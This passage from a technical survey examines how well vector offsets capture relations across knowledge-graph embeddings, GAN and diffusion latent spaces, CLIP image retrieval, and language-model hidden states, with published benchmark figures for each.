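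| System | Year | FB15k-237 MRR, first | FB15k-237 MRR, retrained | WN18RR MRR, first | WN18RR MRR, retrained | WN18RR Hits@10, retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL | 2011 | 0.270 | 0.357 | 0.420 | 0.467 | 51.7 |
| TransE | 2013 | 0.294 | 0.313 | 0.226 | 0.228 | 52.0 |
| DistMult | 2015 | 0.241 | 0.343 | 0.430 | 0.452 | 53.1 |
| ComplEx | 2016 | 0.247 | 0.348 | 0.440 | 0.475 | 54.7 |
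| ConvE | 2018 | 0.325 | 0.339 | 0.430 | 0.442 | 50.4 |

RESCAL, the oldest of the five, rose from third place to first on FB15k-237. It almost matched TuckER, a 2019 system with an MRR of 0.358. TransE gained just 0.019 on FB15k-237, where only ConvE gained less, and 0.002 on WN18RR. That may be partly because its scoring function worked with only two of the training set-ups in the search, while the other systems could use seven.

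Sun and colleagues improved TransE's results on FB15k-237 by giving more weight in training to false facts that the current model scored as plausible, since random ones soon become too easy to be useful. With this method, TransE reached an MRR of 0.332 and RotatE 0.338. Without it, both scored 0.297. On this test, rotations had almost no advantage over offsets. Both sets of results predate current systems, so they can't show how offsets compare with them.

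On WN18RR, by contrast, TransE has half the MRR of the other models but about the same Hits@10. Sun and colleagues attribute this to symmetric relations, which push the offset towards zero. If the offset is zero, the entity nearest to s + r is s itself, so the correct answer can't rank higher than second. A correct answer in second place counts fully towards Hits@10 but only half towards MRR, which probably explains much of the MRR gap. Word analogy tests hide the same problem by excluding the input words from the candidate answers.

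### Which relations need an offset, a matrix or both?

Allen and colleagues tried to predict from the theory of word embeddings which operation each relation needs. They assumed that the features that determine which words occur together also determine which entities are related. This gives three types of relation:

| Type | What the two entities have in common | Example from WordNet | Operation needed |
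|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | Some features, with no fixed difference | Trim down, cut | Matrix |
| Specialisation | Shared features, and one entity has more | Leipzig, urban centre | Matrix and offset |
| Context shift | Shared features, and each entity has its own | Morocco, Atlas Mountains | Matrix and offset |

The matrix selects the features that matter for the relation, and the offset accounts for a consistent difference between subject and object. For the last two types, this gives ‖Ps + r − Po‖, the same formula as in TransH and TransR. Only near-synonyms need neither the matrix nor the offset, because their vectors are almost the same.

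To test the predictions, Allen and colleagues used MuRE, which multiplies the subject by a diagonal matrix, adds an offset, and gives each entity an adjustable number (a bias) that raises or lowers its score. They compared it with DistMult, which has only a matrix, and with two systems that have only an offset: TransE and a version of MuRE without the matrix. These are some of the Hits@10 scores on WN18RR, in percent:

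| Relation | Type | TransE | MuRE, offset only | DistMult | MuRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivationally related form | Relatedness | 93 | 96 | 96 | 97 |
| See also | Relatedness | 59 | 73 | 67 | 73 |
| Instance of (Leipzig, urban centre) | Specialisation | 22 | 52 | 47 | 54 |
| Broader term | Specialisation | 2 | 20 | 19 | 28 |
| Topic (quark, physics) | Context shift | 19 | 43 | 42 | 53 |
| Has part | Context shift | 4 | 31 | 28 | 35 |
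| **All relations** | | 38 | 52 | 51 | 57 |

As predicted, relatedness was the easiest type and the combination of matrix and offset did best overall. TransE almost never found a broader term, although its inventors chose offsets with hierarchies in mind. The other systems also did poorly on this relation, and Allen and colleagues suggest that none of them suits long hierarchies.

TransE did worst, as predicted for systems with only an offset, but offset-only MuRE slightly beat DistMult. TransE and offset-only MuRE represent relations in the same way, so the 14-point difference between them must come from the biases and the training. On a second graph, NELL-995, offset-only MuRE scored 48%, DistMult 51% and full MuRE 52%. TuckER, which has a full matrix for each relation but no offset, also scored 52%.

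Comparing MuRE with and without its matrix gives a more direct test. Adding the matrix raised the score for 20 of the 22 relations in the two graphs and left the other two unchanged. The average gain was only 2 points for relatedness relations, the type that supposedly needs just a matrix, compared with 8 points for the other types. Some relatedness scores were already too high to improve much, but "see also" had room to improve and the matrix made no difference to its score.

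Ranking results also don't show that a model using only offsets can accept many false statements. When Allen and colleagues had models judge individual statements as true or false, offset-only MuRE recognised 24% of the hidden "has part" facts and DistMult only 5%. But offset-only MuRE also accepted many statements that were not in the graph. In a sample from three relations, Allen and colleagues judged about 31% of these to be true, compared with 73% of those accepted by full MuRE.

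The theory was better at predicting what the trained relations would look like. A relatedness relation should have a nearly symmetric matrix, since neither entity has a special role. On a scale from −1 to 1, TuckER's matrices for these relations had symmetry scores of 0.50 to 0.54, compared with 0.04 to 0.13 for all other relations. Relatedness relations should also have short offsets, and in both versions of MuRE their offsets were shorter than those of every other relation. TransE followed this pattern less consistently, with a longer offset for "see also" than for "has part".

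## Does vector arithmetic work on images?

Vector arithmetic works on images to a limited extent. In a network that generates faces, adding one fixed offset can make many different people smile or look older, though it often changes something else too. Adding the offset between two texts can also change which images a search finds. But when researchers counted successes instead of showing examples, this method found a correct image for only 16% of requests, and for 35% when they tripled the offset.

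### Smiling woman − neutral woman + neutral man

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. The discriminator classifies images as real or generated, and training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator misclassifies more of its images. This process does not assign a meaning to any direction in the space of latent vectors.

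Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, built DCGAN, a GAN that turns a latent vector of 100 numbers into an image of 64 × 64 pixels. After training it on about 350,000 pictures of faces, they tried the arithmetic of word analogies on its latent vectors. Smiling woman − neutral woman + neutral man produced a smiling man, and man with glasses − man without glasses + woman without glasses produced a woman with glasses. Doing the same arithmetic on the pixels produced only a noisy overlap, because the faces did not line up.

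The results were unstable when each concept came from a single face, so Radford and colleagues averaged the latent vectors of three faces per concept. One likely reason this helped is that it kept the variance of the result at the level used in training. If each entry of a latent vector has variance v, combining three independent vectors gives a variance of 3v. An average of three vectors has a variance of v/3, so combining three averages gives a variance of v. Because of the averaging, the smiling man need not look like any of the three neutral men, so the demonstration did not test whether the edit preserves a person's identity.

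A word analogy is answered by searching for the word nearest to the computed vector, with the input words excluded. A generator can draw an image from any vector, so no search is needed, but somebody has to judge the image. Radford and colleagues showed chosen examples without a success rate. *GANspection* (2019) repeated the smiling-man sum in a later GAN and also relied on looking at the results.

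Their other demonstration is closer to a test of a shared offset. They calculated a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right. Adding varying amounts of this vector to random faces reliably changed their pose.

### Finding a direction for an attribute

Later researchers replaced hand-picked faces with larger samples. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, introduced a method called InterFaceGAN, which finds the boundary between, for example, faces with and without glasses:

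1. Generate 500,000 faces from random latent vectors, and let an image classifier score each one for glasses.
2. Keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
3. Train a linear classifier on the latent vectors of 70% of these faces. Its boundary is a hyperplane, n · z = 0, where n has length 1.
4. Edit any face by replacing its latent vector z with z + αn. A positive α adds glasses and a negative one removes them.

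They applied this to PGGAN, a GAN with 512 latent numbers. On the held-out 30% of the extreme faces, the boundaries for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses were 96–100% accurate. On the 480,000 remaining faces, accuracy ranged from 75% for age to 90% for pose. The 80% accuracy for glasses is hard to interpret because few of the faces had them, so always predicting "no glasses" might have done as well. The edits are better evidence than the accuracies because they show that moving along n changes the generated image. However, moving too far produces a face that no longer looks like the same person.

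A direction can also come from the latent vectors alone. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) mainly uses StyleGAN, which turns the random vector z into a second vector, w, and feeds w to every layer of the generator. The method samples many values of w and calculates their principal components, the directions along which w varies most. A person then moves along each component and names its effect. The first 20 components contained all the large changes in layout and viewpoint. One of them mixed head rotation with gender, but applying it only to the first three layers left a fairly pure rotation.

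Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, edited images by changing single style parameters. Each layer of StyleGAN computes its style parameters from w with its own affine map, and each parameter controls one channel (one of the feature maps that make up a layer). The version they studied has 9,088 style parameters. Because the maps are affine, a fixed offset in w produces a fixed offset in the style parameters. But w has only 512 numbers, so an offset in the style parameters does not generally correspond to an offset in w, and editing one channel is a finer operation than any edit to w.

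Wu and colleagues found the channel for grey hair by comparing the style parameters of grey-haired faces with the average over all faces and looking for channels that differed strongly and consistently. Between 10 and 30 examples were usually enough. They checked the 30 best candidate channels for each of 26 attributes, and for 16 attributes they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute. They found none for the other ten, which included "young" and "chubby".

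### When adding glasses makes a face older

Adding glasses to a PGGAN face also tends to make it look older and more masculine. Researchers call this entanglement, and Shen and colleagues measured it in two ways. One was the cosine similarity between the directions for two attributes, and the other was the correlation between the attributes in the generated faces:

| Attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
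|---|---|---|
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and age | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Pose and glasses | −0.04 | 0.00 |

The two measures agree closely. Shen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training photographs, in which older men wear glasses more often than other people do.

They reduced the entanglement by projection. If n₁ is the direction for age and n₂ the direction for glasses, the edit uses

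n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

Because the cosine between n₁ and n₂ is 0.38, a step of length 1 along n₁ also moves the face 0.38 along n₂. Subtracting 0.38n₂ from n₁ cancels that movement and leaves a vector about 92% as long as n₁. In the examples Shen and colleagues show, faces then age without gaining glasses or changing gender.

In *InterFaceGAN*, a longer version of the study, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) edited 2,000 faces and scored them again with the classifier. In PGGAN, adding glasses raised the age score a lot, but raising the age hardly affected the glasses score. The cosine between the glasses and age directions is the same whichever one is edited, so it cannot explain this difference on its own. The two scores may respond at different rates, or the generator may not respond linearly.

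A more serious problem appears in StyleGAN's w space, where making a face older can add glasses even though the directions for age and glasses are almost orthogonal. Shen and colleagues conclude that the network has learned an age direction that includes glasses but is nearly orthogonal to the glasses direction itself. Orthogonality therefore doesn't prove that two directions have independent effects, and projecting the glasses direction out of the age direction changes almost nothing.

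Wu and colleagues measured how much editing one attribute changes the others. They edited faces until the classifier's score for the target attribute had risen by a set amount, then averaged the changes in all the other attributes. They call this measure attribute dependency. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, their single channels changed other attributes less than the directions from InterFaceGAN or GANSpace did, at every strength they tried. They also compared whole spaces on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each number affects only one attribute. The random vector z scored 0.31, w 0.54 and the style parameters 0.75. But they found no single channel for "young", so the method leaves the problem of age and glasses unsolved.

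### Directions inside diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, a network estimates the noise in the current image. *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) studies models in which this network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a small grid of features and then expands it again. The paper calls the space of these innermost features h-space.

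Each step combines two terms, both calculated from the estimated noise. One, P, is a prediction of the finished image, and the other, D, points back towards the current noisy image. Kwon and colleagues proved that if an edit shifts the estimated noise in both terms, the effects nearly cancel. They therefore add an offset Δh to the features only when calculating P:

next image = √α · P(with Δh) + D(without Δh)

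where α is a constant for each step. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) later found that edits also work when the offset enters both terms, but are weaker.

Kwon and colleagues report that one Δh has the same effect on different images, that doubling or reversing it strengthens or reverses the change, and that several offsets can be added together. The evidence for the first claim is thin. They fitted an offset for smiling to one face, applied it to others and showed a few results. In all their other experiments, a small extra network calculated a new Δh from each image's features. In one of these, 80 people compared the edits with those of an older method, DiffusionCLIP. They preferred the new edits overall in 95% of choices for ordinary changes to faces and 63% for unusual ones, such as turning a face into a cartoon. These results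 support editing in h-space, but they don't show that one offset works across images.

The structure of diffusion models also makes a shared offset harder to define. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) points out that a GAN has one latent vector per image, whereas a diffusion model has a different latent space at every step. It cites a comparison in which colours that look alike to people had similar representations in StyleGAN but not in diffusion models. *Discovering Interpretable Directions* notes that h-space does not fully determine the image, because the noisy image also carries information from step to step.

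More recently, *Unleashing the Potential of the Semantic Latent Space in Diffusion Models* (2025) used h-space to remove haze from photographs, and found that the features represent different components of a hazy image depending on how much noise the image contains. *The Determinism of Randomness* examined the starting noise and found that moving in some directions changes the meaning of the final image while moving in others does not. Both results suggest that the latent spaces of diffusion models have usable structure, but they do not establish that one attribute offset works across the images current text-to-image generators produce, which vary far more than the aligned portraits used in most of the early demonstrations.

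### Steering an image with a difference between texts

The methods so far need example images or a person to label the directions. CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021, makes it possible to describe the change in words. One network embeds images and the other embeds texts, and training on 400 million captioned images from the internet makes matching pairs similar. For n pairs with embeddings I₁, …, I_n and T₁, …, T_n, all of length 1, training minimises

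−(1/2n) Σ_i { log [exp(I_i · T_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(I_i · T_j / τ)] + log [exp(I_i · T_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(I_j · T_i / τ)] }

The first term rewards picking the right caption for each image, and the second rewards picking the right image for each caption. The temperature τ sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probabilities. If the right caption has a similarity of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.2, the right one counts as about 22,000 times as likely as the wrong one when τ is 0.01, but only 2.7 times when τ is 0.1.

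Nothing in this objective mentions offsets. Still, if CLIP places texts and images in matching positions, the offset from "face" to "smiling face" should be roughly parallel to the offset from a picture of a neutral face to a picture of the same face smiling. StyleGAN-NADA, a 2021 system by Rinon Gal and others, turned this expectation into a training objective, which Kwon and colleagues also used to find their Δh:

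loss = 1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)

Here ΔT is the offset between the two texts, and ΔI is the offset between the original and the edited image. Kwon and colleagues note that aligning the two offsets gives more uniform edits than making the image similar to the target text. The method searches for an edit that forms a parallelogram, so the resulting parallelogram is not a discovery about CLIP.

*StyleCLIP* (2021) combines CLIP with StyleGAN in three ways. The first optimises the latent vector separately for every image and text, the second trains a network to predict a step for each image, and the third uses one direction for all images. *Robust Text-driven Image Editing Method that Adaptively Explores Directions in Latent Spaces* (2023) explains that the third method first averages the text offset, such as "a photo of a face with blond hair" minus "a photo of a face with hair", over many phrasings.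 Averaging reduces noise much as it did for DCGAN. The method then uses 100 images to estimate how each style channel moves CLIP's image embedding, and changes the channels whose effects best match the text offset.

### How often does it work?

Couairon, Douze and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding Arithmetic of Multimodal Queries for Image Retrieval*, built a benchmark called SIMAT to replace examples with a count. It has 5,989 photographs, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "man, sitting on, chair", and 17,996 requests to change one of the three. For a photograph I of a cat on grass and the request "cat → dog", the method calculates

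x = I + λ(T_dog − T_cat)

and returns the photograph J, other than I, with the highest cosine similarity to x. This excludes the input, as word analogy tests do. A separate network, OSCAR, then judges whether the result fits the caption "A dog sitting on the grass".

Since J has length 1, the method ranks photographs by

J · I + λ(J · T_dog − J · T_cat)

This is the 3CosAdd sum with an adjustable weight, and it has the same weakness: similarity to the starting point can outweigh the offset. Suppose three photographs have these similarities:

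| Photograph J | J · I | J · T_dog − J · T_cat | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another cat on grass | 0.90 | −0.07 | **0.83** | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Dog on grass | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.82 | **0.96** | 1.45 |
| Dog on a sofa | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | **1.60** |

With λ = 1 the text offset is too weak to replace the cat, and with λ = 10 it is so strong that the grass no longer matters. The actual results for CLIP, in percent, were:

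| Method | First result correct | One of the first five correct |
|---|---|---|
| Offset added to the image, λ = 1 | 15.9 | 39.2 |
| Offset added to the image, λ = 3 | 35.4 | 67.6 |
| Offset added to the nearest caption | 39.7 | 71.0 |
| Search with the full target caption | 65.9 | 95.6 |

The last row is roughly the best that CLIP could do on this test, because there CLIP receives the complete answer in words. At its best setting, the image-based offset achieves a little over half of that. The difference between the two columns shows how much choosing examples can flatter the method. At λ = 3, picking the best of five results nearly doubles the number of successes.

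Couairon and colleagues then trained an extra linear layer on top of each of CLIP's two networks, using ordinary captioned images and no examples of changes. With the temperature τ set to 0.1, the score rose to 48.2%, and the best λ was 1. That is 32 points better than plain CLIP with λ = 1, but only 13 points better than with λ = 3. Training at a higher temperature requires larger differences in similarity, which probably explains why the offset no longer needed strengthening. Ordinary image search, however, worked better with τ = 0.01.

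Couairon and colleagues removed SIMAT requests that the unchanged photograph would satisfy, but they did not check how often a search for "dog" alone would succeed, ignoring the original photograph. Results on a related benchmark, CIRR, suggest that this matters. Each CIRR query combines an image with a sentence describing a change. *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (2026) found that six recent retrieval models scored 24 to 32 out of 100 with both parts, and only 1 to 9 points less with the sentence alone. On the queries that could not be solved using either part alone, the same models scored just 5 to 8. These models do more than add an offset, so the results do not measure vector arithmetic, but they show how much a benchmark can overstate the ability to combine an image with a text.

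### Why the gap between images and texts matters

CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the same space, so even a perfect caption is some distance from its image. If this gap were the same vector everywhere, it would not affect SIMAT results. Subtracting one text embedding from another cancels anything that all texts share, and anything that all photographs share adds the same amount to every candidate's score without changing their ranking. The cancellation is a good reason to add the difference between two texts to an image instead of adding a text directly.

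The results imply that the mismatch goes beyond a constant shift. In the CLIP model with the extra layers, adding a text offset to a caption's vector led to the right caption 82% of the time, but adding one to a photograph's vector led to a right photograph only 48% of the time. The two tasks have different candidates, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Replacing CLIP's text network with one based on FastText word vectors raised the first figure to 94% and left the second at 48%. More regular text offsets therefore did not help with images, which suggests that the offsets between texts do not match those between images well enough.

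Further training can improve the match. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) added terms to CLIP's objective that pull matching pairs together and spread the embeddings more evenly, which raised the SIMAT score at λ = 1 from 36.0 to about 42.5. In *Geodesic Multi-Modal Mixup for Robust Fine-Tuning* (2022), ordinary fine-tuning on captioned images raised it from 34.5 to 42.3. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't specifically target the gap but helps about as much, so a smaller gap probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. *Finetuning CLIP to Reason about Pairwise Differences* (2024) trained CLIP on descriptions of how two images differ. Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, then produced images that fitted the intended description better when given sums of CLIP's text embeddings.

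### Which colour belongs to which object?

If embeddings compose additively, the embedding of "red cube" is a vector for "red" plus a vector for "cube". Replacing "red" with "blue" then adds the same offset whatever the object is, so the offsets are parallel. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) studies this kind of compositional structure in vision-language models.

Additive composition fails for scenes with two objects. The embedding of "red cube and blue sphere" would be

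red + cube + blue + sphere

which is also the embedding of "blue cube and red sphere". The sum lists the ingredients but does not bind each colour to its object. Couairon and colleagues raise the same objection to sentence embeddings that add up word vectors, because such sums ignore word order. To tell the two scenes apart, the embedding needs a further term that depends on "red" and "cube" together, like the product terms that break parallelograms in word embeddings. The offset from red to blue then differs between cubes and spheres. An embedding cannot have both exactly parallel offsets and correct binding, though it could come close if the extra terms are small but large enough to detect.

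SIMAT does not test binding directly, since its requests never swap attributes between two objects. However, the method often made a related error, returning a photograph that contained the right new object but in a different relation to the subject.

### Can one offset serve every image?

A single direction is a good approximation for many edits. *StyleCLIP* introduced its third method because the steps that its second method calculated for different faces often pointed in similar directions. *StyleMC* (2021) found that 128 images are enough to compute a stable direction for a text prompt, and it then applies that direction to any image.

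GANSpace also reports directions that work on only some faces. A direction that adds wrinkles to adult faces has no significant effect on a child's face, and one that adds lipstick to women's faces does little or nothing to men's. Härkönen and colleagues call these "disallowed combinations" and think the network learned them from its training photographs. Text offsets also depend on the starting image, because someone has to supply a neutral text that describes it. The offset from "cat" to "dog", for example, makes little sense for a photograph of a horse.

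Part of the difficulty is that an offset changes an attribute by a fixed amount, while people usually want to set it to a fixed value. Let n be a direction of length 1 for smiling, and suppose that a face with n · z = 2 has a broad smile. A neutral face at −1 needs an offset of 3n, but the same offset would push a face that is already at 2 to 5, where PGGAN's faces start to lose their identity. An affine map can set the value instead:

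z′ = (I − nnᵀ)z + 2n

where I is now the identity matrix. The matrix removes whatever smile the face has, and 2n adds the desired one, so the neutral face and the smiling face both end up at 2. Like the map from cities to states, it sends different starting points to the same value. It would still not put wrinkles on a child, because the generator's response to that coordinate depends on the rest of the latent vector.

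## Does adding and subtracting vectors work inside language models?

Adding and subtracting hidden states solves some analogies, and it works much better after a matrix extracts the relevant information from them. In Llama-2-7b, such a matrix raised accuracy from 47% to 80%, though the correct answer only had to be nearer than the other words on a short list. Adding certain vectors to a model's hidden states can also make it name a capital or an opposite. Some of these vectors act roughly like an offset between two words. Others specify which task to do, and later layers find the answer.

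### Meaning mixed with everything else

Word2vec trains an embedding only to predict which words appear nearby, but a language model's hidden state contains much more. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) give the example of "boat" in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. A model may encode that a boat floats and carries people, and also that the word is English, lowercase and singular, starts with "b" and looks like "coat". The hidden state also holds information from earlier words and whatever the later layers need to predict the next token.

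The extra information can hide a parallelogram. Suppose the first two coordinates encode meaning and the third encodes spelling, with Greece at (0, 0, 5), Athens at (1, 0, 1), China at (0, 3, 2) and Beijing at (1, 3, 6). Then Athens − Greece + China = (1, 3, −2). The nearest word is China, at a distance of 4.1, while Beijing is 8 away. Without the third coordinate, the result is (1, 3), which is exactly Beijing's position.

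Real models mix meaning and spelling in the same coordinates, so deleting a single entry can't remove only the spelling. Feucht and colleagues instead built a matrix from the model's own weights to keep the meaning and suppress the rest.

### Using the heads that copy meanings

Each attention layer has several heads, which copy information from one position to another. In Llama-2-7b, a head's value matrix V reduces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers to 128, and its output matrix O maps those 128 numbers to 4,096. The product OV therefore determines what the head would copy from any hidden state.

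Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified two kinds of copying head. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word and are responsible for tasks such as translating the word. Token induction heads copy exact tokens, which is essential for repeating nonsense. Disabling the token heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

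For the analogies, Feucht, Wallace and Bau added up the matrices of the top 80 concept heads, out of 1,024 heads in the model:

L = Σ_h O_h V_h

The test then has three steps:

1. Put the same phrase before every word, as in "She travelled to Athens", and take the hidden state at the word's last token in a chosen layer.
2. Multiply each hidden state by L.
3. Calculate L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China and check whether L·Beijing is the nearest vector.

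This method reached 80% accuracy, compared with 47% for raw hidden states. For capital cities, it did as well as the model did when given five examples in a prompt.

Feucht and colleagues took the candidate answers only from the words in each task. The category of common capitals has 23 pairs, so there are 46 candidates and a random guess is right about 2% of the time. This is easier than the original Google test, which required the right answer from the whole vocabulary. But Feucht and colleagues did not exclude the input words, which made the task harder, and wrong answers were often input words. The 80% is therefore not comparable with the earlier benchmark scores, but the improvement over raw states is informative because both methods used the same candidates.

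Vector arithmetic gave similar results for spelling with a matrix built from the token heads, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either matrix, but verb forms such as "searches" worked only with the token-head matrix, possibly because the ending reflects grammatical agreement more than meaning. The token-head matrix was also much better than raw states for identifying a word's first letter, although Feucht and colleagues still list this many-to-one task among the failures. Opposites such as "possible" and "impossible" also failed, as expected for a symmetric relation.

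As a control, the researchers summed the matrices of all the heads. The sum did worse than the selected heads on most tasks, but not on adverbs, comparatives or superlatives, so the choice of heads does not explain the success on those three. Keeping only the 256 strongest of L's 4,096 directions did not reduce accuracy, so the useful structure seems to occupy a small part of the space.

These results may explain why Liu and colleagues found only weak parallelograms in the raw hidden states of other models. But the results come from one model, Llama-2-7b, released in 2023. The experiment also only reads hidden states, so it doesn't test whether the model uses this arithmetic to recall a capital.

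### Parallel according to which inner product?

Multiplying by L changes the angles between vectors, which amounts to choosing a different inner product. The same choice arises at the output head, where Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch examined whether paired words such as "king" and "queen" differ by parallel vectors. The output head has one vector γ(y) for each token y, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the probability of y after a text x as

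p(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where λ(x) is the final hidden state. To test for parallel differences, one subtracts γ(king) from γ(queen), does the same for other pairs, and compares the directions.

As with word embeddings, stretching a coordinate changes the angles between vectors, but here it can leave the model's behaviour unchanged. If we multiply the first coordinate of every γ by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every λ by 3, all the dot products stay the same, so the model gives every token the same probability. But two differences between γ vectors that were at right angles, (1, 1) and (1, −1), become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. In general, multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse transpose of A gives an equivalent model.

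Exactly parallel differences remain parallel under any such change, but real differences are only roughly parallel, so a test's result depends on the coordinates, and choosing them requires a justification. Park and colleagues proposed a "causal inner product", which puts concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, at right angles. It also places λ and γ in one shared space. Researchers can then add a direction obtained from word pairs to a hidden state, which should make words with the corresponding attribute more likely.

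*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, credits this framework with connecting three meanings of "linear": a subspace that contains a concept, a classifier that detects it, and an intervention that changes it. Yao and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent.

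### A vector that turns Poland into Warsaw

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) provided the clearest early evidence that a model itself adds something like a relation offset, in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They applied the output head of GPT2-Medium, a small model with 24 layers, to the hidden state after every layer. When the prompt asked for the capital of Poland, the top token was "Poland" from layer 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. The change came from the vector that the feed-forward network (MLP) in layer 19 added to the hidden state.

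To find out whether this vector would work for other countries, they gave the model a meaningless repeating text, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally continue with "China". They then replaced the outputs of the last few MLPs with the vector from the Poland prompt, which moved "Beijing" to the top. They tested vectors for three tasks in this way, each taken from a single prompt:

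| Task | Correct word ranked first (%) | No real effect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 21.3 | 37 |
| Capitalising a word | 53.5 | 4 |
| Past tense | 7.8 | 19 |

These scores are lower than Feucht's, but the test was much harder because the right token had to rank above every other token in the model's vocabulary, including the input word. Even when the right token did not come first, its rank usually improved. By mean reciprocal rank, capitals went from about 10th to 3rd place, and irregular past tenses improved about as much as regular ones. Subtracting the capitalisation vector turned capital letters into lowercase ones, as expected if the vector acts as an offset.

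The mechanism has limits. Replacing the output of one MLP moved the right word up the model's ranking, but not to the top, so several layers probably make similar additions. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the method worked well for capitalisation but only weakly for the other two tasks. Merullo and colleagues also checked six more tasks for the same sequence, in which the input word appears first and the answer later. They did not find it when several inputs shared an answer, as with people and their nationalities, and found it only some of the time for plural nouns.

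It also seems specific to facts recalled from training. When the prompt already contained the answer, "Warsaw" appeared without "Poland" coming first. Removing 24 MLPs from BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, reduced accuracy on a question about colours by 17% when the model could copy the answer and by 73% when it had to capitalise the word itself.

### Vectors that specify a task

A vector can also make a model produce opposites, which no offset between words can do. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, obtained such vectors from prompts that demonstrate a task with examples, such as a list of words and their opposites. They did this in three steps:

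1. Record the average output of each attention head at the end of prompts that demonstrate the task correctly.
2. Run the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Choose the heads with the largest effect across all tasks (ten in GPT-J) and add up their average outputs for the task in question.

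The sum is the task's function vector. The researchers added it to the hidden state about a third of the way through the model, using prompts that contained a word but no examples. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They counted only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector activates.

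The same function vector produces "small" from "big" and "big" from "small", so later layers must do something different for each word. As further evidence, function vectors work best in early and middle layers and have almost no effect in late ones, where an offset between words should still work. The vectors that Merullo and colleagues found show the opposite pattern.

Todd and colleagues also considered whether a function vector merely makes a class of words more likely, such as the names of capitals. Passed through the output head, the vector for capitals does give "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". They therefore built new vectors that matched the output probabilities of the original, either for its top 100 tokens or for all of them. The accuracies in GPT-J, in percent, were:

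| Task | Function vector | Matched on top 100 tokens | Matched on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalising a word | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Country to capital | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Past tense | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Plural nouns | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

Making the right class of words more likely accounts for much of a function vector's effect for capitals, but very little of it for opposites and translation. Todd and colleagues accept that part of a function vector may act like an ordinary offset.

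Function vectors sometimes form parallelograms with tasks, instead of words, at the corners. For a list of countries, researchers calculated a vector for "capital of the last country" as "copy the last" + "capital of the first" − "copy the first". With this vector, GPT-J gave the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it saw ten examples of the task. The same construction failed for translating the last word into French, where GPT-J was right 6% of the time, compared with 45% when it saw ten examples.

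Lee and Vijayan (2026) argued in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems* that models solve such tasks by simple algebra within a few directions. Their evidence is weak. For each layer and each of 30 principal components, they predicted the answer token's coordinate from the coordinates of the question word and the separator. The best three fits had an average R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.65 to 0.99, compared with at most 0.02 when they shuffled the answers. But these are the best three of at least 840 fits, and each predicts only one coordinate. A coordinate that reflects position in the prompt could also fit well, because each answer is next to its question. Lee and Vijayan never used the algebra to find an answer word. Changing the hidden state along the best components usually changed the model's answer, but they did not check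 whether the new answer was the one the algebra predicts.

### Offsets between whole sentences

Parallelograms can also arise because a hidden state is a sum of parts. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, derive them from tensor product representations, a theory of how vectors can encode structure. For the sequence 2, 1, 7, a plain sum of three number vectors would lose the order. The theory therefore combines each item (the filler) with its position (the role):

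f(2) ⊗ r(first) + f(1) ⊗ r(second) + f(7) ⊗ r(third)

Here f ⊗ r is a table in which every entry of f multiplies every entry of r. The hidden state is an affine function of this sum. Changing the second number from 1 to 5 leaves the other terms alone, so they cancel when we subtract:

⟨2 5 7⟩ − ⟨2 1 7⟩ = W vec[(f(5) − f(1)) ⊗ r(second)]

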